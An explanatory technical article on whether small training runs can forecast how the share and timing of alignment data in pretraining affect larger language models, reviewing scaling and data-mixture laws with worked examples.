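# Predicting from small training runs how the share and timing of alignment data in pretraining will affect larger models

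## What is alignment data in pretraining, and what would a forecast of its payoff be?

Alignment data is text that developers add to a language model's training corpus, or rewrite within it, to make the finished model behave more safely or more in line with intended values. It can be a short story in which an AI system accepts being switched off, a web page about a massacre retold with its historical context, or a dialogue in which an assistant declines to help with a fraud. Developers must choose how much to include and when in training to include it, and testing the options at full size takes a lot of compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Compute grows roughly with model size times the amount of text, so a model a fiftieth of that size, trained on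 a fiftieth of the text, needs about 1/2,500 of the compute. This saving is the reason to use small runs to forecast what the same choice would do in a large model.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Pretraining starts from random parameters. The training program runs the model over a huge corpus, compares the probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual score is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%,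 and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining kept the same next-token objective but used a smaller, more selective mix of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the models could handle. These stages produced a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turned it into one through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

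The boundaries of midtraining are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. In Olmo 3, midtraining came to less than 2% of the pretraining tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the largest model of another open family had 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of midtraining, roughly an eighth as many. An instruction to put alignment data "in midtraining" therefore doesn't specify exactly when the data should appear or how long the phase should last.

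### Kinds of alignment data

Synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well are the most direct kind of alignment data. Tice and colleagues used other language models to write research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned action, and has reasons for avoiding the alternative.

Other kinds of alignment data start from harmful text already in the corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite the milder pages (1 to 3) to keep the facts and explain the harm. One page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst pages (4 and 5) into refusals, which are dialogues where one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines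 and says why. They then turned the refusals into "moral education" articles to teach the same lesson outside the dialogue format.

Tagging leaves a harmful passage in place and labels it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker for unsafe content at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage. During generation, a modified search looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the marker next. The payoff of tagged data therefore depends partly on how developers run the model after training.

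Instead of adding alignment data, a developer can filter out harmful pages, or pages about AI, and replace them with other data. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced the flagged data by sampling again from the pages they had kept. But filtering can backfire. A model that Maini and colleagues trained only on pages with a harm score of 0 complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on raw data, at least after unrelated fine-tuning on mathematics.

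### From 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters

This line of work more or less begins with *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens with three separate goals: less toxic text, fewer leaks of personal information, and Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the corpus. Conditional training did best overall. In this method, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment according to its score, trained on everything, and started each generated text with the "good" marker. The samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Filtering out low-scoring documents was also competitive, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general capability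 more than any other method.

Korbak and colleagues also tested starting the feedback later. They took ordinary checkpoints from halfway and nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used feedback-based training for the remaining tokens. On the personal information measure, where lower is better, the late starts ended at 0.0018 and 0.0023, while feedback from the beginning reached 0.0013. These results suggest that starting earlier helps, but they can't show that timing caused the difference, because a later start also meant less labelled text.

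Their results include a small forecast. Scores under conditional training and filtering kept falling throughout the run with no clear plateau, so the researchers inferred that a larger training set would lower them further. They could extrapolate only to more tokens, not to more parameters, because they had one model size. The scorer that labelled the training text also graded the output, so the measure was about as close to the training signal as possible.

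Maini and colleagues moved to 1.7 billion parameters in 2025, and their full set of interventions cut the rate of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. In early 2026, Sam, Goyal and colleagues kept that model size and varied when the interventions began, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Tice and colleagues went to 6.9 billion parameters, with synthetic documents at about 1% of tokens, and listed scaling laws for alignment pretraining as future work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* covers a model the size of its o4-mini. By September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* had described the midtraining variant as an increasingly active research direction, with mixed evidence on how well its effects hold up under post-training.

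The three studies, of models with 124 million, 1.7 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, used different data, methods and measures (a toxicity classifier, harmful requests and two-choice scenarios), so their results cannot be combined into a trend across model sizes.

### What a scaling law does

For loss, such curves exist. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to predict the result of a run that nobody has made. The standard one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues:

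L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the added loss from a finite model, which shrinks as a power of N, and the third is the added loss from finite data, which shrinks as a power of D. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points recovered from a figure in the original paper, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The entries in the table are calculated from those constants rather than measured, for three models with 20 training tokens per parameter.

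| Parameters N | Tokens D | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.44 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The original runs covered 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, so only the middle row lies within the range of the data. The last row extrapolates to a larger model. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 on E alone, which is about a fifth of the loss that a larger model and more data could still remove at 70 billion parameters.

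Even here the details of the fit matter. The refit was necessary because the original optimiser had stopped too early; the constants that it produced implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best use of compute, where the corrected fit implies about 20. The form of the equation matters too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that a plain sum of the two penalties errs most when model size and data are badly out of proportion, and raised the sum to a fitted power k to let them interact:

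L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

On their own grid of runs, the average error for models that were larger and trained longer than any in the fit fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. When the fit included only the runs that used the least compute, the error fell from 14.6% to 1.2%. For a loss of 2, a 5% error is 0.1, which is half the gap between the last two rows of the table.

None of these formulas includes a term for alignment data. D is the total number of tokens, whatever their content, and L is the average loss over all kinds of text. Mixture laws include the share of each data source as a variable, but they still predict loss, while the payoff of alignment data is a change in behaviour.

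### Share and exposure count

The amount of text in a 1% share of alignment data grows with the training corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-million-parameter model trains on 2 billion tokens, 1% of which is 20 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trains on 140 billion tokens, 1% of which is 1.4 billion. If the developer uses the same 20 million tokens for the larger model, their share drops to about 0.014%. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents average about 740 tokens, so a 1% share is about 27,000 documents for the smaller model and 1.9 million for the larger one.

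The share is the fraction of training tokens that come from the alignment data. The exposure count is the total number of alignment tokens or documents. If the payoff depends on the share, the amount of alignment text has to grow with the corpus, whereas a fixed collection would be enough for a corpus of any size if the payoff depends on the exposure count. Tice and colleagues list which of the two matters as an open question. A series of small runs that holds the share constant while the corpus grows also raises the exposure count, so it cannot by itself separate their effects.

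Current practice widens the gap because models now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports hundreds to thousands for recent production systems. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 3,100 per parameter. One per cent of that corpus is 220 billion tokens, more than twice the 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text that Maini and colleagues described as the largest synthetic safety dataset at the time. The 20 million tokens from the small run would be about one millionth of the corpus.

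### What a forecast has to state

The payoff of alignment data is how much it changes a stated measure of behaviour, compared with the same training without it. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the base model's misalignment rate fell from 45% to 9%, a payoff of 36 percentage points. A forecast gives such a number before anyone trains the large model. A hypothetical forecast would be: "These synthetic documents, at 1% of tokens throughout the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, followed by this fine-tuning and preference training, will lower the misalignment rate on this question set by 20 percentage points, give or take 5."

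The forecast must name a particular collection of data, since refusals and stories about AI are different interventions. It should state share and placement separately because they easily change together. Sam and colleagues started their interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, and the later starts also delivered less alignment data. The target size has to cover tokens as well as parameters, for the reasons just given. The forecast should also describe the later training, because users interact with the post-trained model, and Tice and colleagues found that post-training dampened the effects they measured. Finally, it should specify what the comparison run trains on. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to an unchanged 500 billion, which is a slightly different experiment from replacing 5 billion of them.

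The payoff can also be hard to measure in small runs. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score at chance on some tasks, with differences too small to distinguish from noise. On a two-choice question about deception, a model that cannot follow the scenario will pick the misaligned answer about half the time with or without alignment data, so the measured payoff will be near zero even if the data would change how a more capable model behaves. A forecast needs an error margin because without one it is compatible with almost any result.

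*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applies this discipline to a related problem. It defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Canale preregistered the measurements, publishing the analysis plan before the results were in. The pilot study covers fine-tuning of finished open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so it does not answer the question about pretraining data. Canale wrote in October 2026 that alignment had no scaling law comparable to those for loss.

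A developer may not need the full forecast. Often the question is only which of two options is better, and small runs are enough if they rank the options correctly. Suppose, in another invented example, that training on stories lowers the misalignment rate by 3 points in a 100-million-parameter model and training on refusals lowers it by 2, while in a 7-billion-parameter model the reductions are 30 and 10 points. The small runs would give the right ranking but not the size of the benefit in the larger model. The ranking can also change with size. To guard against this, the K2 Team chose its data mix by the benchmark scores predicted for the production scale, rather than simply taking the winner of the small trials. Some decisions depend on the size of the effect even when the ranking is certain. Alignment data lowered the average score of Tice and colleagues' post-trained models across seven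 capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the data reduces misalignment.

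## How do mixture laws predict the effect of a data source's share?

A mixture law adds the share of each data source to a loss formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, so a developer can predict the loss for a mixture that nobody has trained on. Researchers fitted the laws below to ordinary sources such as web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, not alignment data. These laws are still the closest thing to a forecast for alignment data, and researchers have tested some of them on models larger than the ones they used to fit them.

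### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two sources, GitHub code and general web pages. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, in which code made up between 25% and 75% of the tokens. For models of the same size and training length, they subtracted a constant from the loss on each source and took the logarithm of the remainder. Plotted against that source's share, the results formed a straight line, so the remainder shrinks exponentially as the share rises. For m sources the law becomes

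L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + … + t_im h_m)

L_i is the loss on test text of type i, and h_1 to h_m are the shares of the sources, which add up to 1. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove at this model size and training length, and k_i sets the scale of the part that the mixture can change. Each t_ij measures how source j affects the loss on text of type i, and a negative value means that more of source j lowers the loss. For example, if t_ij were −2 and the other sources had no effect (invented values), each additional ten percentage points of source j would multiply the part that the mixture can change by about 0.82.

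Ye and colleagues chose this form from four candidates, which they fitted to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and tested on eight others. On those eight, its predictions of the loss on code were off by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. They ruled out a power law in the share, the usual form in scaling laws, because it predicts infinite loss as the share approaches zero. Real losses stay finite because a model learns something about code from other text. Predictions at zero share matter for alignment data because its benefit is measured against a run that contains none.

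The fitted values of t_ij also show which sources affect each other. With five broad kinds of text, most values linking different kinds were close to zero, so the loss on each kind depended mainly on its own share. But dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

The constants hold for only one model size and training length. To predict losses for a larger model, Ye and colleagues combined the law with scaling laws for training length and model size. They trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each of 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens. They extrapolated each loss curve to 100 billion tokens, and then extrapolated across model sizes to 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the exponential law to the 20 predicted losses and used it to choose a mixture. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture needed only 73%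 of the training steps to match the final loss of a model trained on the standard mixture. The predicted losses were somewhat too low, which the researchers attributed to the two extrapolations, but the predicted ranking of the mixtures was correct.

### The additive and joint laws

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the shares, the model size and the number of tokens into a single formula. Their additive law is

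L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^(g_1) + … + C_m h_m^(g_m)) + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on a chosen target text, which need not come from any of the training sources. E, A, a, B and b have the same roles as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. C_j measures how much source j helps with the target, and g_j measures how quickly that help levels off as the source's share grows. If g_j is below 1, the first tokens from the source help the most. The formula has 5 + 2m constants, which must be fitted separately for each target text.

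The second term contains all the shares but neither N nor D. A larger model or a longer run therefore lowers the curve of loss against share by the same amount everywhere, so the share with the lowest loss and the difference in loss between any two mixtures are the same at every scale. If the benefit of alignment data followed a law like this, a developer could measure it in one small model and apply the result to larger models without extrapolating.

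The joint law lets the mixture change how much the model gains from scale:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^(g_1) + … + C_m h_m^(g_m)) + A_h/N^a + B_h/D^b

A_h = (P_1 h_1 + … + P_m h_m)^p

B_h = (Q_1 h_1 + … + Q_m h_m)^q

The P and Q values and the exponents p and q must also be fitted, which brings the total number of constants to 5 + 4m. The shares now appear in the same terms as N and D. For example, a source with a low Q reduces the penalty for having little data. This helps a lot in a short run but less as D grows, so the best share of the source changes with the length of training. Shukor and colleagues also tried letting the exponents a and b depend on the mixture, but found no significant improvement and kept them constant.

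### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer mixes web pages with alignment documents and measures the loss on held-out dialogues in which an assistant behaves well. Both sources help, since web pages teach most of the language. Call the share of alignment documents h, and let C be 4 for web pages and 2 for alignment documents, with both exponents g equal to one half. The mixture term is then

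1/(4√(1 − h) + 2√h)

The term equals 0.250 with no alignment documents. At h = 0.2, the denominator is 3.58 + 0.89 = 4.47, and the term falls to its minimum of 0.224. Under the additive law, the best share is therefore 20% for every model size and training length, and raising the share from zero to 20% always lowers the loss by 0.026.

The example for the joint law keeps the same mixture term and lets only the data term depend on the shares. It uses a Q of 600 for web pages and 520 for alignment documents, with q equal to 1 and b equal to one third. The data term is then (600 − 80h)/D^(1/3), which is 0.30 − 0.04h at 8 billion tokens and 0.06 − 0.008h at 1 trillion. The best share is now about 35% at 8 billion tokens and 22% at 1 trillion. The table gives the reduction in loss relative to a run without alignment documents.

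| Share of alignment documents | Additive law, any scale | Joint law, 8 billion tokens | Joint law, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| 35% | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

A developer who used the short run's 35% share in the long run would end up only about 0.002 above the lowest achievable loss, because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. The short run predicts the size of the benefit less accurately, since the reduction in loss at a 35% share is about 40% larger in the short run than in the long one.

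### Fitting and solving a law

The first step is to choose training mixtures that differ enough to show what each source does. Shukor and colleagues spread their mixtures evenly over the possible combinations, giving every source at least a minimum share. Ye and colleagues started from the largest share each source could supply and halved it repeatedly.

The next step is to train small models on those mixtures. In their main language-model experiment, Shukor and colleagues used seven sources. They trained 412-million-parameter models on 60 mixtures, 834-million and 1.1-billion-parameter models on 40 each, and 1.4-billion-parameter models on 20. The longest run reached 46 billion tokens. The researchers mostly held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) constant instead of lowering it towards the end, as developers usually do. This let them treat the loss at many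 points in a run as the results of shorter runs.

A computer then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33, and the search can settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. To avoid this, Shukor and colleagues started the search from random values and made random jumps between solutions.

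To test the fitted law on runs not used to fit it, Shukor and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on four new mixtures for up to 100 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model on one mixture for 150 billion. Their breakdown by target text lists the law's average errors on the 3-billion-parameter runs, as percentages of the actual loss.

| Target text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
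| C4 (web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

For a loss of 2, the additive law's errors range from 0.006 on C4 to 0.09 on Wikipedia. The joint law has more constants, so it necessarily fitted the small runs more closely on every target, but it predicted the larger models better on only two of the seven. The effect of a share is the difference between two predicted losses, so an error common to both cancels out. The predictions of Ye and colleagues, for example, were too low but in the right order. An error of 0.09 that varied from one mixture to the next, however, would obscure the 0.026 effect in the invented example.

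The last step is to solve for the best shares. The algorithm starts from some mixture, multiplies each share by a factor that is larger if raising that share makes the predicted loss fall faster, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and repeats. A developer who cares about several kinds of text can minimise the sum of the predicted losses on them, with extra weight on the important kinds.

Shukor and colleagues used the additive law to find two mixtures and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. One mixture was chosen to minimise the average loss over the seven sources. The other was chosen to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset for aligning models that was not among the training sources. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture did best overall and scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on the average-loss mixture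 scored 32%, compared with 30% for equal shares and 25% for the dataset's natural proportions. Guessing among MMLU's four options would also give 25%.

### The cost of the small runs

The fitting runs used about 2.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, roughly four times the 6.3 × 10^21 of the 7-billion-parameter test run, although forecasting from small runs is meant to save compute. Shukor and colleagues later found that they could have used fewer mixtures, about 10 for three or four sources and about 20 for six or eight, although they tested six and eight sources at only one model size. By the same count, ten mixtures at each of the four model sizes would still take about 8 × 10^21 operations, more than the test run.

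Fitting on small runs saves compute when the target run is much longer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, as in the K2-Horizon family, needs about 9 × 10^23 operations, roughly 37 times as many as all the fitting runs combined. But predicting that run also requires extrapolating much further than the test did. The test went from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, a factor of five, and from 46 to 150 billion tokens, a factor of about three. Going from 46 billion to 22 trillion tokens is a factor of nearly 500.

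### Assuming that the ranking holds

Another approach takes much less compute and predicts only which mixture will be best, not the large model's loss. It assumes that if one mixture beats another in a small model, it will also do so in a larger model trained for longer, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call rank invariance in *RegMix*. The additive law implies rank invariance because the difference in loss between two mixtures stays the same at every model size and training length.

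Liu and colleagues trained 512 models with 1 million parameters, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources, for 1 billion tokens. Together, these runs used about 2% of the compute needed for a single 1-billion-parameter model. They then fitted regressions to predict the loss on general web pages from each source's share of the mixture. To test the predictions, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on new mixtures for 25 billion tokens. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.97 for a regression built from decision trees and 0.88 for a linear one. The mixture predicted to be best was the best of the 64. For a fixed compute budget, training more small models helped more than training each one for longer, which stopped improving the ranking after about 250 million tokens.

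Mixtures that perform similarly can still change rank even when the correlation over widely different mixtures is 0.97. Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes and found a broadly consistent trend, but no more than 10 of them kept the same relative order at every size, and no more than 11 did across different lengths of training. The learning rate of the small runs can also affect the order.

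Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, found that the better of two mixtures depended on the length of training. They kept the model at 774 million parameters and worked out one mixture for a budget of 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, then trained with both mixtures at both budgets. Each mixture gave the better result at the budget it was made for, measured by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The perplexities were 46.13 against 46.31 at 0.3 billion tokens, and 26.97 against 27.09 at 1.2 billion. Each gap is about 0.004 in loss, roughly a tenth of the advantage that both mixtures had over equal shares. The theory predicts a reversal in this direction, but gaps this small are weak evidence.

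The theory assumes that each source contributes its own term to the loss, β/n^γ, where n is the number of tokens from that source and β and γ are constants for that source. In the best mixture, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount, βγ/n^(γ+1), because otherwise swapping tokens between sources would lower the loss further. If the token budget grows until this amount falls to a tenth of its original value, the best n for a source grows by a factor of 10^(1/(γ+1)). Suppose two sources start with equal shares and have exponents γ of 0.2 and 0.5. Their token counts grow by factors of 6.8 and 4.6, so their shares become about 60% and 40%. The source with the smaller exponent gains share because its benefits level off more slowly.

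The best amount of each source grows by its own fixed power as the budget grows, so the best amounts at two small budgets determine those at any larger one. Kang and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.6 billion tokens to project mixtures for 3 and 10 billion. At 3 billion, their mixture reached an average perplexity of 21.12, compared with 21.74 for the method of Liu and colleagues. In the projections, Wikipedia and scientific papers lost share as the budget grew, while the more varied web text gained. Alignment documents that repeat a few lessons might behave like Wikipedia, in which case the best number of them would keep rising with the corpus but their best share would fall.

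Under the joint law, the best mixture drifts similarly in models that Shukor and colleagues trained on text and images together. The best share of documents that combine text and images fell with longer training, and the best share of plain text rose with model size. But models trained on the mixtures from the additive and joint laws performed about equally well. Across these experiments, the best mixture shifts with scale, but ignoring the shift has so far raised loss only slightly.

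Errors in fitting a mixture law can do more damage. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several existing methods for choosing mixtures amount to minimising average loss under different assumed mixture laws. The methods gave inconsistent results because they set the laws' constants inaccurately. Estimating the constants throughout training and adjusting the shares to match lowered perplexity by up to 12 points compared with using shares learned in shorter runs.

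### Competition for capacity

These formulas describe curves without explaining them. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a mixture law from two mechanisms, which they call capacity competition and noise reduction. They treat training text as a collection of skills. Common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, occur in every source. Rare skills each occur in only one source, and the rarest are the most numerous. A model's size limits how many skills it can hold.

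The model capacity left after the common skills goes to whichever specialised skills lower the training loss most. A skill lowers the loss more when its source has a larger share, so raising the share of code adds coding skills and pushes out the least useful skills from other sources. The loss on Wikipedia can therefore depend on the share of code even if code contains nothing about the topics in Wikipedia.

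In experiments, the best training shares often differ clearly from the weights the developer gives to the loss on each kind of text. Competition alone would not predict this. Training minimises the sum of the losses weighted by the training shares, so if competition were the only effect, the best shares would equal the developer's weights. A developer who cared equally about four kinds of text would train on 25% of each.

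Dai and Zheng explain the difference through noise. A model learns each skill from a finite number of examples, and its error on that skill falls as it sees more of them. With some letters changed to avoid clashes with the formulas above, their law for the loss on source i is

L_i = E_i + c_i/x_i^(u_i) + A_i/(D h_i)^(v_i)

E_i is the loss that remains at any scale. x_i is the number of skills from source i that fit in the model, counted from the most common to the rarest, which depends on N and on the shares of all the sources. The constants c_i and u_i set how much loss the missing skills cause. In the last term, D h_i is the number of tokens from source i, and A_i and v_i set how fast the noise falls as that number grows. Sources that are harder to learn have more noise to remove, so the best mixture gives them a larger share than their weight in the target.

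In this law, a source's share therefore determines how well it competes for the model's capacity, while its exposure count determines how accurately the model learns the skills that fit. As the amount of data grows and the model size stays fixed, the noise disappears and the best mixture approaches the target weights.

The derivation applies to linear regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, so its relevance to language models depends on how well the formula fits their results. Dai and Zheng fitted the formula to some of the mixtures used to train Liu and colleagues' 64 large models, then predicted the results for the others. The average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law. For the 17 sources, their formula needed 85 constants, while the additive law needed 595.

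They also tested whether the law, fitted to small models, could find good mixtures for larger ones. With four sources, they fitted it to models of 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, and calculated the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. At the larger scale, this mixture gave a lower loss than both the best mixture for the small scale and the mixture from the additive law. With seven sources, they fitted the law at 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, and calculated the best mixture for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. The calculated mixture again beat the small-scale one, and it tied with the mixture that Shukor and colleagues had obtained from a much wider range of runs, including some at about the target size.

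This is the most direct evidence so far that small runs can be used to predict how the best mixture shifts. But the test evaluated the choice of shares, not the predicted loss, and covered a factor of 3.5 to 8 in model size and 2 to 3 in data.

### Applying the laws to alignment data

Shukor and colleagues report a minimum share of 10% for each source in their fitting runs. With seven sources, no source could exceed 40%. The solved mixtures sometimes fell outside this range. The best mixture for OpenHermes contained no Wikipedia, and the researchers set its share to 1% by hand. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues were also well below the minimum, at about 1% of tokens, and the comparison run had none.

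The choice of formula matters most at these low shares. Under the exponential law, the first percentage point of a source has about the same effect as the second. In the invented example for the additive law, the first point gives two fifths of the largest possible benefit, solely because of the square root. In Dai and Zheng's law, the noise becomes infinite at a share of zero, and they left out observations with zero shares when fitting it. At moderate shares, the formulas can be almost indistinguishable. When Shukor and colleagues compared them on held-out mixtures at a single scale, the average errors were 0.12% to 0.19% for the additive form and 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential one. A close fit at moderate shares is weak evidence of what happens between zero and 1%, particularly if a source has no effect until its share passes some threshold. Fitting a law for alignment data would require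 training runs at zero and at several very small shares.

The laws also assume that the mixture stays fixed throughout training, so they have no variable for when in training a source appears. A developer who adds alignment data only during midtraining breaks this assumption. Ye and colleagues tested a similar case by continuing to train a partly trained 70-million-parameter model for 10 billion tokens on mixtures of its original data and Python code. The two-source version of their law fitted the final losses on four mixtures and correctly gave the share of Python at which the loss on the original data would stay the same. They tested only one model size and one starting point.

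Another assumption is that every source has an unlimited supply of new text. Shukor and colleagues call this unrealistic for scarce, high-quality data, and alignment documents are usually data of this kind. A developer who runs out has to write more or train the model on the same documents again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses this situation.

Finally, these laws predict loss. If a developer chose refusals as the target text, a mixture law would forecast how well a larger model predicts the wording of refusals. A model can predict that wording well and still comply with harmful requests. The OpenHermes mixture shows that lower loss on well-chosen text can accompany better test scores, but those tests measured knowledge and reasoning.

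The regression method of Liu and colleagues is more flexible because its outcome variable can be a benchmark score, and it could also be a misalignment rate. But models with 1 million parameters would probably score at chance whatever mixture they were trained on, so the regression would have only noise to fit.

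## What counts when the share is tiny: the percentage or the number of documents?

Alignment data usually makes up about 1% of a corpus or less, and published results conflict on how much such a small share can do. Under the additive mixture law, the first documents from a source help the most if its exponent is below 1. In the earlier invented example, a 0.1% share would give roughly a third of the benefit of a 1% share. Experiments on facts and simple skills suggest instead that a model may learn nothing from a source until its share passes a threshold. Research on planted documents suggests that the outcome depends on the exposure count and hardly at all on the share.

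### Biographies that a model never learns

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed educational web pages with biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences were in a new order, with wording drawn from five templates for each attribute. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence about one attribute and checked whether it produced exactly the right value.

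They first trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up 10% to 40% of the data. At every share, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose quickly to above 60% once model size passed a threshold, which was lower for higher shares. They then kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the share.

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
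|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% or less of the data, and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Random guessing would score about 0.4%. The validation loss also changed abruptly, which suggests that the jump in accuracy wasn't just a result of scoring only exact answers, a method that can make gradual progress look sudden.

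At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even with much longer training. The researchers extended the 70-million-parameter run sixteenfold, to 512 billion tokens, which showed the model each biography about 3,000 times. They extended the 410-million-parameter run fourfold, to about 200 exposures per biography. They also measured how many training steps the smaller model needed to reach 40% accuracy. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the number of steps grew in proportion to one over the share, but below 40% it grew much faster. At a 25% share, the model needed more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares, and more than twice the steps predicted by an exponential curve.

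All these shares are far larger than those of alignment data, but each is split among biographies of hundreds of thousands of unrelated people. At a 20% share, each of the 320,000 biographies makes up about 0.6 of every million training tokens. A source's total share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many separate things the source is meant to teach.

### The knapsack argument

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity to store the biographies. One biography contains about 46 bits of information, based on the number of possible values for each attribute, so 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 bits per parameter, which would give this model a capacity of about 140 million bits.

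Gu and colleagues explain the failure by what else the model could do with that room. As in Dai and Zheng's competition for capacity, a fully trained model keeps whatever lowers the loss most per unit of space, like someone packing a knapsack. Storing one more bit about a person lowers the average loss in proportion to how often that fact comes up in training. This frequency is h × p, where h is the share of biographies in the corpus and p is the frequency of the fact within the biographies. Storing more about web text lowers the loss too, but with diminishing returns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^a, the next unit of capacity lowers it by aA/M^(a+1), and web text makes up 1 − h of the corpus. A fact is worth storing only if

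h × p > (1 − h) × aA/M^(a+1)

Below this threshold, the model performs best if it uses all its capacity for web text. The biographies are all equally frequent, so they cross the threshold together, which produces the jump. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, and the remaining ones are less useful, so rarer facts become worth storing. When h is small, 1 − h is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(a+1). The number of exposures doesn't appear in the formula because the theory assumes that training has converged.

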